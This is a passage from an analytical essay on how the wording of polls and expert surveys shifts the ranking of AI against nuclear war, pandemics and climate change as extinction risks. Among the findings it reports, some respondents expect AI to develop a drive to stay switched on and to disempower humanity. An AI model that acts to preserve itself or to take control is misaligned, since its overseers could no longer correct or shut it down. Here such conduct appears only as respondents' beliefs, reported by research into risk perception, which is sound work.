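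Exxon had hired the researchers after the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989, when it expected to face damage claims based on such surveys and so stood to gain if the method looked unreliable. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, later wrote that Exxon did not influence their choice of topics or how they did the work.

The economist Richard Carson disputes that people are generally insensitive to scale. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997), he points out that Kahneman never published a statistical test of the Ontario result. Reading the amounts off Kahneman's graph, he found that people would pay about 50% more for all the lakes. He also counts more than 30 tests that gave different amounts to separate groups, and argues that a clear description and a believable programme usually prevent the problem. If people doubt that a programme can save 200,000 birds,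 for example, they have no reason to pay more for it.

Asking the same person about both amounts doesn't always help. *Internal and external scope in willingness-to-pay estimates for threatened and endangered wildlife* (1999) found that separate groups offered more for a larger set of species, but people who valued both sets did not offer more for the larger one. The researchers were surprised, since a direct comparison should make the difference easier to notice.

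Critics and defenders also disagree about how much more people ought to pay. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, were still arguing over what counts as an adequate response more than twenty years after the bird study. Under economic theory, people should not pay less for more of something they want, but Carson notes that the theory doesn't determine how much more they should pay. Budgets also limit how much more people can pay. A reader of the online article *Scope insensitivity* objects that someone who would spend $100 to save 10 swans can't spend $1 million to save 100,000.

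This objection doesn't justify flat answers about probability, because people don't have to pay to give a higher percentage. It also doesn't explain why each further death might add less to how bad a disaster feels, an effect psychologists call psychic numbing. If numbing affects ratings of catastrophes, a war that kills a billion people and an event that kills everyone could get nearly the same score.

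### Is extinction much worse than losing 80% of humanity?

The philosopher Derek Parfit believed the loss of the last survivors would be a far greater tragedy than all the deaths before it, because it would also end humanity's future. He expected most people to disagree. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested his prediction by asking people to compare no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of the world's population and one that kills 100%. Participants who ranked these outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%.

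The table gives the share who thought the second step was bigger. Other versions of the question were about zebras instead of people, or sterilisation instead of death. One added a reminder that survivors could recover and have a long future. In another, they were certain to recover and eventually live in a world without war, crime or sadness.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
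|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Ideal future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

(The last column comes from only 65 people, whom the researchers found through an effective altruism newsletter and online groups devoted to existential risk.)

Most members of the public did not think extinction was uniquely bad. Their answer follows from counting deaths, because going from 0% to 80% of people dead kills four times as many as going from 80% to 100%, so it isn't scale insensitivity in the usual sense. The plain question seldom made people think of the future that extinction would prevent, and one short reminder of it roughly doubled the share who thought the step from 80% to 100% was bigger. But the reminder mentioned only that consideration, so the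 higher figure isn't necessarily people's more careful opinion.

People can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about which hazard is the greatest threat. Someone who thinks extinction is only somewhat worse than a disaster that spares a fifth of humanity will worry most about the hazard most likely to kill a large part of the population, which the XPT superforecasters thought was nuclear weapons. Those who share Parfit's view will worry most about the one most likely to kill everyone, which the superforecasters thought was AI. The people most committed to reducing existential risk nearly all share Parfit's view, so when they call AI the greatest danger, they may mean something different than the public does.

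The results in the second and third columns come from the same researchers' replications. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) repeated a simpler question from the 2019 research, on whether extinction would be bad at all. In the original, 78% of Americans said it would. In the new surveys, 66% to 69% of Americans and 70% of Chinese participants did, though these surveys added "neither good nor bad" as an answer. The new research did not repeat the comparison between 80% and 100%.

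### Do people's priorities follow their probabilities?

Coleman and colleagues also tested whether people respond to the number of lives at risk. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction would have to be this century before preventing it should be society's highest priority. Half first answered the same question about a danger that would kill everyone in a city of one million. Answering about the city first lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%.

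This is a large change, but the threshold remained high if expected deaths are what matters. With a world population of about 8 billion, a 1 in 8,000 chance of extinction has the same expected death toll as the certain loss of the city, and the 9.5% threshold is 760 times higher than that. People may have good reasons not to count expected deaths, such as a stronger duty to help those suffering now, but their answers clearly were not proportional to the number of lives.

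The lower threshold also had no detectable effect on how people divided resources between preventing extinction and issues such as healthcare and education. In another experiment, 568 Americans either took a short course on multiplying probabilities by consequences or went straight to the questions. The course didn't change their thresholds or priorities, but people who took it gave lower estimates of extinction risk, with a median of 5% against 12% for the others. If estimates can fall by more than half while priorities stay the same, we can infer little from a list of people's priorities about the probabilities they have in mind.

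The priority people gave to preventing extinction also depended on whether they had to compare it with other issues. In one survey, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. When a different sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

### Rating likelihood and impact separately

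Many surveys ask people how concerned they are about a danger, or how severe it is, and record one number that combines how likely they think the danger is with how bad it would be. The "likely impact" rating in the World Economic Forum's survey also combines the two. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) asked about them separately. In October 2023, 118 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences and 396 registered US voters rated 18 ways that advanced AI could cause harm in "the next decade or two". These included lost privacy, financial crashes, terrorism, war between the United States and China, and human extinction. For each, respondents moved one slider for likelihood, from 0% to 100%, and another for impact, from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

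Voters rated both likelihood and impact higher than the experts did. But both groups judged the existential scenarios (a dystopia run by AI, the collapse of civilisation and extinction) less likely than other harms, such as economic ones, and greater in impact. A single rating of concern would have hidden this pattern, because a likely harm with a modest impact can get the same score as an unlikely harm with an enormous impact.

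An example with invented figures shows how much this can matter. Suppose three people have the same beliefs about AI, nuclear war and a natural pandemic, shown in the first two columns, and differ only in how they turn those beliefs into one rating of concern.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Impact | Impact counts for three quarters | Simple average | Likelihood × impact ÷ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
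| AI | 10 | 95 | 74 | 53 | 10 |
| Nuclear war | 30 | 80 | 68 | 55 | 24 |
| Natural pandemic | 60 | 35 | 41 | 48 | 21 |
| AI's rank | 3rd | 1st | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |

People who agree about the dangers can still rank AI first, second or third. AI's rank might differ between two surveys only because one question drew more attention to how bad the outcome would be.

Multiplying likelihood by impact works only if the impact scale is proportional to the harm. Suppose the AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the war 1 billion and the pandemic 20 million. The expected deaths are then 800 million for AI, 300 million for nuclear war and 12 million for the pandemic, which puts AI first instead of last. The order changes because the table's impact rating for AI is less than three times the pandemic's (95 against 35), while the AI death toll is 400 times as large.

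Gruetzemacher and colleagues' impact slider has the same limitation, since respondents could rate extinction no higher than "catastrophic", a label they could also choose for a stock market crash. "A decade or two" is also vague, because at a constant risk, 5% over one decade becomes almost 10% over two. All 18 scenarios involve AI, so readers can't use the ratings to compare it with other hazards. If a survey asked separately for each hazard's probability by a fixed date and the number of deaths it would cause, readers could see which answer moved AI up or down the list.

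## Opinion polls: how the form of the question moves AI up or down

Most public polls ask people to choose causes of extinction from a list, name causes themselves, or say how worried they are. Few ask separately for a hazard's probability and its death toll. AI's rank depends heavily on the form of the question. In YouGov's September 2025 poll on the end of the world, 1,101 US citizens could choose up to three likely causes of extinction, and 12% chose AI. In October, YouGov asked 1,770 US adults on behalf of Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% answered somewhat or very likely.

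The two results are compatible, because a person can think AI likely to destroy humanity and still think three other dangers likelier.

### One choice, three choices, no list, or a rating

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults to choose the single most likely cause of extinction from a short list, which is the most restrictive form of the question. YouGov lists eleven named causes and lets respondents choose up to three. YouGov (2025) also asked 1,128 US citizens this question in August 2025, six weeks before the September poll.

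In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 adults in Britain to write down the three things most likely to lead to extinction in the next 100 years, without giving them a list to choose from. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

In the last form of the question, people rate each cause separately. In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 US citizens how likely each of nine causes was to end the human race. It also asked how concerned they were about each cause they hadn't called impossible. The table counts everyone who answered at least "somewhat". Some of the likelihood figures come from a radio station's summary of the poll, 98 Rock's *1000 people were asked what will end humanity. Heres the breakdown* (2023).

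| Question | Place and date | Nuclear war | Climate change | Pandemic | Asteroid | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one | US, April 2023 | 42% | 2nd | 8% | 3rd | 4% |
| Choose up to three | US, August 2025 | 55% | 34% | 26% | 22% | 16% |
| Choose up to three | US, September 2025 | 51% | 35% | 26% | 25% | 12% |
| Name three, no list | Britain, July–August 2024 | 42% | 58% | 37% | 25% | 9% |
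| Rate likelihood | US, April 2023 | 70% | 53% | 56% | 50% | 44% |
| Rate concern | US, April 2023 | 66% | 52% | 53% | 37% | 46% |

(The "no list" row counts all weapons of mass destruction as nuclear war, and all dangers from space as asteroids.)

### How a second choice disappears

A question that allows one answer records only first choices. Suppose 100 people rank four hazards in these three ways.

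| | 40 people | 35 people | 25 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nuclear war | Climate change | Pandemic |
| Second | AI | AI | AI |
| Third | Pandemic | Nuclear war | Climate change |
| Fourth | Climate change | Pandemic | Nuclear war |

If each of the 100 people may choose only one risk, nuclear war gets 40%, climate change 35%, a pandemic 25% and AI 0%. If each person chooses three, AI gets 100%, nuclear war 75%, a pandemic 65% and climate change 60%. AI moves from last to first although nobody has changed their mind. Most people would also choose AI in a direct comparison with any one of the other risks. For example, 60 of the 100 rank it above nuclear war.

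The effect is much weaker in the real polls. When Rethink Priorities allowed only one choice per person, AI got 4% of the choices. In August 2025, YouGov's respondents made about two choices each, and AI got 8% of the total. Pandemics' share rose from 8% to 13%, while nuclear war's fell from 42% to 26%. This suggests that AI and pandemics are more often people's second or third choice than their first. But the polls were more than two years apart, and YouGov's list was longer, which tends to spread answers more thinly.

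### What a list reminds people of

Without a list, people can only give causes that come to mind. Elsey and Moss compared their results with a 2023 YouGov poll that let Britons choose up to three causes from a list. AI was chosen by 17% from the list, compared with 9% who named it unprompted. Climate change was chosen by only 38% from the list, compared with 58% who named it unprompted.

Part of the difference comes from how many answers people gave. Nearly all of Elsey and Moss's respondents gave three, while YouGov's seem to have given about two, which would lower YouGov's figures for every cause. AI still did better on YouGov's list. Elsey and Moss suggest two possible reasons. People may not think of AI as a danger until they see it listed, or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly. The list would create some of the concern in the first case and reveal existing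 concern in the second. Their survey can't distinguish between the two.

Even without a list, the researchers had to decide how to group the answers. As separate categories, climate change came first at 58% and nuclear weapons second at 42%. In broader categories, war or weapons of mass destruction of any kind came first at 75%, ahead of climate and other environmental problems at 65%. AI's 9% doesn't depend much on the grouping. Earlier surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, which Elsey and Moss cite, found similar shares naming AI unprompted in the United States (7%) and the Netherlands (11%).

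### Ratings and the meaning of "concerned"

When people rate causes separately, rating one high doesn't require them to rate another lower. In YouGov's 2023 poll, one in ten Americans were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes, and 17% were not concerned about any. Unless these people distinguished between "very" and "somewhat" concerned, their answers don't show how they would rank the causes.

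The headline percentages also combine "very likely" and "somewhat likely" answers. A person who thinks nuclear war is very likely to end humanity and AI only somewhat likely to do so counts equally toward both percentages. This is probably partly why AI comes much closer to nuclear war in the ratings than in the other question forms.

AI also ranked differently on the two ratings. It came seventh of nine causes for likelihood, behind asteroids and "an act of God", but fifth for concern, ahead of both. It was the only cause that more people were concerned about than considered likely, though the difference was small (46% to 44%). For asteroids, 37% were concerned and 50% considered them likely.

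A rating of concern can combine how likely people think a danger is with how bad it would be, and Rethink Priorities points out that it may also reflect how anxious they feel. Its survey therefore asked about worry and probability separately. Only 28% said they worried a fair amount or more about AI's negative effects in daily life, while 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years and 22% thought so for fifty years. YouGov's likelihood question had no deadline, so its 44% may include people who were thinking of the distant future.

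Earlier questions in the survey mattered less than one might expect. YouGov had first asked about AI alone, in a poll of 20,810 adults that same month. Respondents had just answered questions about whether AI would overtake human intelligence and whether developers should pause, and one of those questions quoted fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". 46% were concerned about AI ending the human race. After criticism on social media, YouGov removed those questions, added the eight other causes, and got 46% again.

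Context may have mattered more in 2025. In the September survey, questions about God, the Bible and the Rapture came before the list, and AI fell from fifth place in August to seventh. But the drop from 16% to 12% is about the largest that chance alone could plausibly produce in samples of this size. Volcanoes and a religious apocalypse were so close to AI that a small change moved it down two places.

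### The part of the order that survives

Nuclear war, climate change and pandemics rank above AI in all six rows of the table. The rest of the order is less stable. Most rows put nuclear war above climate change, but climate change ranks higher when people name causes themselves. Asteroids rank above AI in most rows, but below it when people rate their concern. Pandemics fall below asteroids when people may choose only one cause. Climate change and pandemics also swap places in the ratings, although the differences there are small enough to be due to chance.

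The size of AI's deficit also depends on the form of the question. When people had only one choice, ten times as many chose nuclear war as chose AI, but only 1.4 times as many were concerned about nuclear war as about AI. The lists also don't show how probable people think any of these events are. In an earlier US survey by Rethink Priorities, which Elsey and Moss cite, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's two-format survey showed that such estimates can fall sharply when the same people answer in another form.

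### Party, age and country

The national order also conceals large differences between groups. These figures are from the August 2025 poll.

| Chosen among up to three | Democrats | Republicans | Aged 18–29 | Aged 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 56% | 55% | 61% | 56% |
| Climate change | 56% | 12% | 49% | 26% |
| Pandemic | 35% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Asteroid | 19% | 25% | 13% | 24% |
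| AI | 12% | 18% | 21% | 11% |

Republicans ranked AI above climate change, and the youngest adults ranked it third, one point ahead of pandemics. Each group had fewer than 300 respondents, so neither lead is reliable. Nuclear war, by contrast, got almost the same share from both parties.

The limit of three choices makes such comparisons hard to interpret, since a group can appear more worried about AI simply by being less worried about another danger. A Republican who doesn't choose climate change, for example, has a choice left for something else. Elsey and Moss offer the same explanation for a result that surprised them in Britain, where voters for the right-wing party Reform UK were the most likely to name AI and less likely than most to name climate change.

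Concern about AI also varies with how much people use it. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. For nuclear weapons, the figures were 70% and 69%. An online panel with many AI users would therefore place the two dangers much closer together than a panel with few. But Chapman University's 2026 survey of Americans' fears found that heavy users worried less about AI, according to Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026), so AI won't necessarily rise in the rankings as more people use it.

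Most multi-cause polls cover Britain or the United States, but the Elders' *Existential threats* covers five countries. The Elders, a group of former political leaders, commissioned a survey of 10,659 people in Brazil, India, Indonesia, South Africa and the United States in August 2024. Overall, 76% agreed that climate change was a significant threat, 71% said the same of pandemics and 60% of AI. AI again came below the other two, although "significant threat" covers much more than extinction. In the same survey, 81% were worried about losing jobs to automation and 80% feared cyberattacks that use AI.

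Only 62% of Americans called climate change a significant threat, which implies an average of about 80% in the other four countries. AI may therefore be closer to climate change in the United States than elsewhere, but The Elders report the AI figure only for the five countries combined. The figure for nuclear weapons isn't directly comparable, because respondents were asked whether these weapons were a source of insecurity, and 58% said they were. Someone who believes nuclear weapons deter attack could answer no and still consider nuclear war the greatest danger.

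### What the invasion of Ukraine changed

British polls from 2022 show how quickly news can change the ranking. In January, 43% of Britons named nuclear war among the most likely causes of extinction, and 42% named climate change. Within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February, YouGov found that nuclear war had risen to 61%, while climate change was at 41% and the other causes had hardly changed.

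The other causes could stay where they were because people could choose more than one. In January, YouGov (2022) allowed up to three answers and people gave about two on average, so many of them could add nuclear war without dropping anything. If each person had been limited to one answer, an 18-point rise for nuclear war would have had to come from the other causes, and Britons would have seemed less worried about the climate or pandemics.

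It was reasonable to think nuclear war more likely after the invasion, and Ord thought so too. But the poll doesn't measure how much people's estimates rose. The figure for nuclear war goes up when someone moves it from fourth place to third, but not when someone who had already chosen it becomes far more frightened.

The effect partly faded and then returned. Nuclear war stood at 38% in a 2016 YouGov poll and at 55% in 2023, a year after the invasion. By January 2025 it had reached about two thirds in a YouGov poll reported in *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction* by London CND, which campaigns for nuclear disarmament. When two causes are as close as nuclear war and climate change were in January 2022, their order depends on the month of the survey.

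### AI's movement up to late 2026

Concern about AI has also risen and fallen. After the 46% of April 2023, a survey of 1,110 US adults in late 2024 found 36% concerned that AI would end the human race, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*

By September 2026, public warnings had become more frequent and more specific. On 8 September, for example, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 73% of Americans concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported another poll that month, in which about two thirds saw at least a moderate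 risk that AI could destroy humanity.

The difference between the 46% of 2023 and Quinnipiac's 73% should not be read as a trend, because Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival, which is easier to agree with than the claim that it will end the human race. Other wording seems to lower the figure. When YouGov asked in March 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 41% were concerned.

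YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* is better evidence of change because it compares concern in 2023 and September 2026 by ideology. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Both groups lived through the same three years of AI progress, so their politics, or the media they follow, may have affected how they interpreted it.

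Another YouGov poll that month, reported in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), found a similar divide, with 53% of Democrats calling the risks of AI very serious, against 29% of Republicans. The August 2025 list had shown the opposite, with Republicans choosing AI more often than Democrats. Opinion may have changed in the intervening year, but the form of the question could also explain the reversal. Democrats had used many of their three choices on climate change and pandemics, whereas a rating let them express concern about AI as well.

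These September polls asked only about AI, so they can't show whether it has overtaken any other cause of extinction. YouGov's list is from September 2025, a year earlier. If Americans' worry about nuclear war had grown by the same amount since then, AI's place would be unchanged.

Chapman University's fears survey compares AI with other dangers, though not as causes of extinction. In the spring of 2026, the fear that AI would harm politics ranked third and the fear that it would harm the economy ranked seventh, both above climate change. But Marketplace reports that fears of AI replacing people at work and harming personal relationships ranked just below climate change. Whether Americans fear AI more than climate change therefore depends on which harm from AI the question describes.

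An AI item had outranked climate change before. The table gives the share of Americans who were afraid or very afraid of each in the two previous years, from Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024) and *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025).

| Fear | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI replacing people in the workforce | 46.8% | 49.2% |
| Climate change affecting where I live | 38.4% | 41.5% |

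In Chapman's 2024 and 2025 surveys, the fear of losing jobs to AI was about eight points ahead of climate change. In 2026 it came just below climate change, even though AI entered the top ten for the first time. Chapman may have changed the wording of the climate item. The 2024 and 2025 lists each have one entry beginning with "AI", while the 2026 survey asked about at least five separate harms from AI. More entries gave AI more chances of a high place, so part of its rise may come from the questionnaire.

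### A likely danger but a low priority

People who think AI is likely to cause human extinction don't necessarily want politicians to deal with it first. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. The poll found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely and did not list AI.

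These figures imply that only about 2% of voters both expected extinction from AI and put AI among their top two issues. Roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely listed AI, compared with about 5% of other voters. Believing that AI will probably end humanity therefore made hardly any difference to whether people named AI as a priority, and most of those who named it must have had other reasons, such as jobs.

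The title's claim that these voters don't care goes too far. Letting voters pick only two issues hides their third choices, just as letting respondents pick only one cause of extinction hides their second choices. A voter who puts AI just behind the cost of living and healthcare counts the same as one who never thinks about it. Lakshya Jain, who runs the magazine's polling, argues that the danger remains theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly.

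Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey gives some support to the idea that people respond more to everyday harms than to extinction. Those who expected AI to do more harm than good were much more likely to worry about it, and worry was more closely linked to this expectation than to the belief that AI might cause extinction. The researchers suggest that people find job losses easier to imagine than the end of humanity, and may feel that they can do more about them.

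The pattern looks quite different when respondents can choose any number of priorities. In January 2022, YouGov asked Britons about each danger separately, including whether the government should prepare for it.

| Danger | Among the most likely causes of extinction | Government should make plans |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 43% | 79% |
| Climate change | 42% | 81% |
| Asteroid | 25% | 57% |
| Volcano or tsunami | 23% | 61% |
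| Bees dying out | 16% | 72% |

Far more people wanted plans for each danger than thought it a leading cause of extinction, and the dangers ranked in a different order. The loss of bees came last of the five for likelihood but third for planning, well ahead of asteroids. People may think governments can protect bees more easily than stop an asteroid, or they may want to save bees whether or not human survival depends on them. Support for planning against AI was 27% in 2016 and had grown more since then than support for planning against any other danger.

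American answers about AI also depend on whether the question limits how many issues people can choose. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. People can support such a rule without putting AI above healthcare or the economy, which they may have to do when naming their top two issues, so the 86% doesn't show whether they consider AI a greater danger than nuclear war.

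## Surveys that ask specialists about one danger at a time

In polls that list several causes of extinction, the same people answer about all of them. Specialists mostly answer about their own field, so to see how they rank the dangers, we have to combine figures from separate surveys. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, and in 2024, nuclear specialists also gave a median of 5% for a nuclear catastrophe.

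The two figures are similar but describe very different events, and nobody in either survey said which danger was greater. The nuclear specialists estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people, about one person in 800, by 2045. The AI researchers estimated the chance that humanity would die out or permanently lose control of its future, and most of them were given no deadline for the event.

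### What has to match

Two panels' estimates can be validly compared only if both panels estimate the same outcome over the same period, answer on the same kind of scale and have similar habits of answering. Readers can check the outcome and the period in the wording of the questions. The scale matters because people can give enormously different estimates when they answer in percentages rather than as "1 in X". Habits of answering are harder to check because they include how high a person's estimates generally are.

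When one person answers about both dangers, dividing one answer by the other removes that person's general level. When the answers come from two people, it doesn't. In the model of individual answers, if an AI researcher and a nuclear specialist have the same stretch factor:

log(researcher's AI answer ÷ specialist's nuclear answer) = difference in general level + stretch factor × difference in standing + difference in remainders

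Suppose both think nuclear war is twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but the AI researcher's answers run four times as high.

| | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| AI researcher | 4% | 8% |
| Nuclear specialist | 1% | 2% |

A ranking that takes the figure for each danger from the specialist in that danger would put AI first, with AI at 4% and nuclear war at 2%, even though both specialists rank nuclear war first. A fourfold difference is not extreme, since specialists and superforecasters in the XPT differed by a factor of seven or eight on the same hazard.

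Researchers could try to measure the difference by asking each panel about the other's hazard as well as its own. This would be better than asking both panels about a third danger, such as an asteroid impact. That method would not have worked in the XPT, where the experts and superforecasters agreed about natural disasters but not about AI.

### Three versions of one question

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the survey of AI researchers in October 2023 and reported it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, offering $50 each. It received 2,778 responses, from 15% of those with a working address.

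The researchers randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause and period | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

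Losing control of AI is only one way that advances in AI could lead to this outcome, so its probability can't be higher than the probability for all AI advances. Yet the median estimate was 10% for loss of control and 5% for all AI advances. The group's smaller 2022 survey had produced the same medians. Describing how the disaster would happen may have made it easier to imagine. The means differ much less than the medians, perhaps because many people choose round numbers, so a few changed answers can move a median from 5% to 10%.

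Adding a 100-year limit left the median at 5%. The respondents may have expected any such disaster to come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the time limit.

Individual answers also varied widely. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or higher. The means are about two to three times the medians, so someone compiling a ranking could use the same question to put AI at 5% (the median) or 16% (the mean).

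The wording affected forecasts of AI progress even more. The respondents' combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every job only by 2116. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) note that only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about jobs also came after others about particular occupations. The researchers can't say how much either difference contributed to the gap.

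These answers are three years old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its lead researcher, Katja Grace, still described the results as "coming soon" in the organisation's *FAQ*, dated October 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute has since started surveying a panel of AI experts repeatedly, as described in *Introducing LEAP*. The panel's figures also need careful reading. The institute first reported one result as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the experts had predicted what share of the panel would later say that such progress had happened. Their average answer was 23%. The institute corrected its wording after readers objected. An expert who was certain that progress would be slow, but expected a quarter of the panel to disagree, would have answered 25%.

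### Who replies, and what they know

A response rate of 15% is a problem only if the other 85% think differently from those who responded, and some do. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions because he thought many of them assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics did the same, the medians are too high.

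AI Impacts argues that the bias is small. Its invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Women were less likely than men to respond and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia were also less likely to respond, but they gave higher estimates of the risk, so having too few of them would have lowered the survey's overall estimate.

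Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, which is the best evidence that the figure did not come from people with a strong interest in AI risk. But it also means that researchers answer 5% when they have hardly considered the subject. Those who had thought about it a lot gave a median of 9%. They may have learned something the others didn't know, or they may have read about the risk because it already worried them.

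For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and received 111 responses. The answers formed two clusters. Some respondents saw future AI as a tool that its owners could switch off, and thought other people overstated the risk of catastrophe. Others saw it as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

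People in the first cluster tended to know less about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only its name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to think that people overstate the risk, but the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

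Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The survey can't establish this, because people who are already worried have more reason to study the subject. About one respondent in eleven was a safety researcher, and most of them came from a fellowship that Field took part in. They knew the terms and were much more worried than the other respondents. The correlation between familiarity and worry is weak enough that this group could have produced part of it.

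Field also had respondents read a short text, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

Surveys that reach different parts of the field get very different results. In the 2023 survey, 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance that AI better than humans at every task would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes a forecasting survey in which three quarters of respondents gave more than 10%. Epoch AI characterises them as junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. In February 2026, 59 people attending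 a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100. All three groups could be called AI experts, but a ranking based on either of the last two would place AI much higher.

### What nuclear specialists estimated

The Forecasting Research Institute also ran the 2024 nuclear survey, with the Open Nuclear Network. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked for the probability that by 2045 nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period.

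| Group | Respondents | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| US public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

The researchers emailed 514 specialists and also advertised through professional networks. They asked people to nominate two colleagues who would agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would disagree. Of the 171 specialists who met the experience requirements, 110 took part. Both surveys produced a median of 5%, but the typical specialist spent about seven and a half hours on two questionnaires and wrote 3,800 words of explanation, while the AI researchers spent about a quarter of an hour. We don't know whether more time would have raised or lowered the AI figure.

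People who study a danger may overrate it, and Williams and colleagues tested this on a small scale. They asked specialists where a nuclear catastrophe would most likely begin if one occurred. Those who chose to answer detailed questions about the Korean Peninsula gave it a 28% chance, compared with 20% among the other specialists. For the other three conflicts tested, such as India and Pakistan, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Specialists don't seem to exaggerate the risk from their own region much. But all of them worked on nuclear weapons, so this can't show whether they exaggerate the risk of nuclear war compared with AI.

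The superforecasters' answers show how much two panels of the same kind of people can differ. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. At a constant risk, that is about 1.4% by 2045. Any war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, so the chance of 10 million deaths should be higher. Yet the 2024 group put the chance of 10 million deaths by 2045 at 1%. That group was smaller, and it answered two years into the invasion of Ukraine, which should if anything have raised its estimate. Since two panels of superforecasters can give inconsistent answers, a twofold difference between AI researchers and nuclear specialists means very little.

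Nuclear specialists also give very different figures for different outcomes. Williams and colleagues converted the results of several earlier surveys into a chance per year, and the table includes the same calculation for their own survey.

| Survey | Outcome | Implied chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 79 security specialists, 2005 | A nuclear attack | 2.2% |
| 11 nuclear specialists, 1997 | Use of nuclear weapons in combat | 0.68% |
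| 110 nuclear specialists, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths | 0.25% |
| 12 nuclear specialists, 2022 | More than a tenth of humanity killed | 0.11% |

The highest figure is 20 times the lowest. A writer who wanted to argue that nuclear war was the greater danger could compare the 2005 figure with the AI researchers' estimate without misreporting any numbers.

### Putting both surveys on one scale

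The AI question with a 100-year limit is the easiest to compare with the nuclear survey, once the nuclear figure is converted to the same period. If the yearly risk stays constant, a 5% chance over about 21 years becomes about 22% over 100.

The nuclear specialists did not estimate how many of those nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction or permanent disempowerment, so the table uses several possible values.

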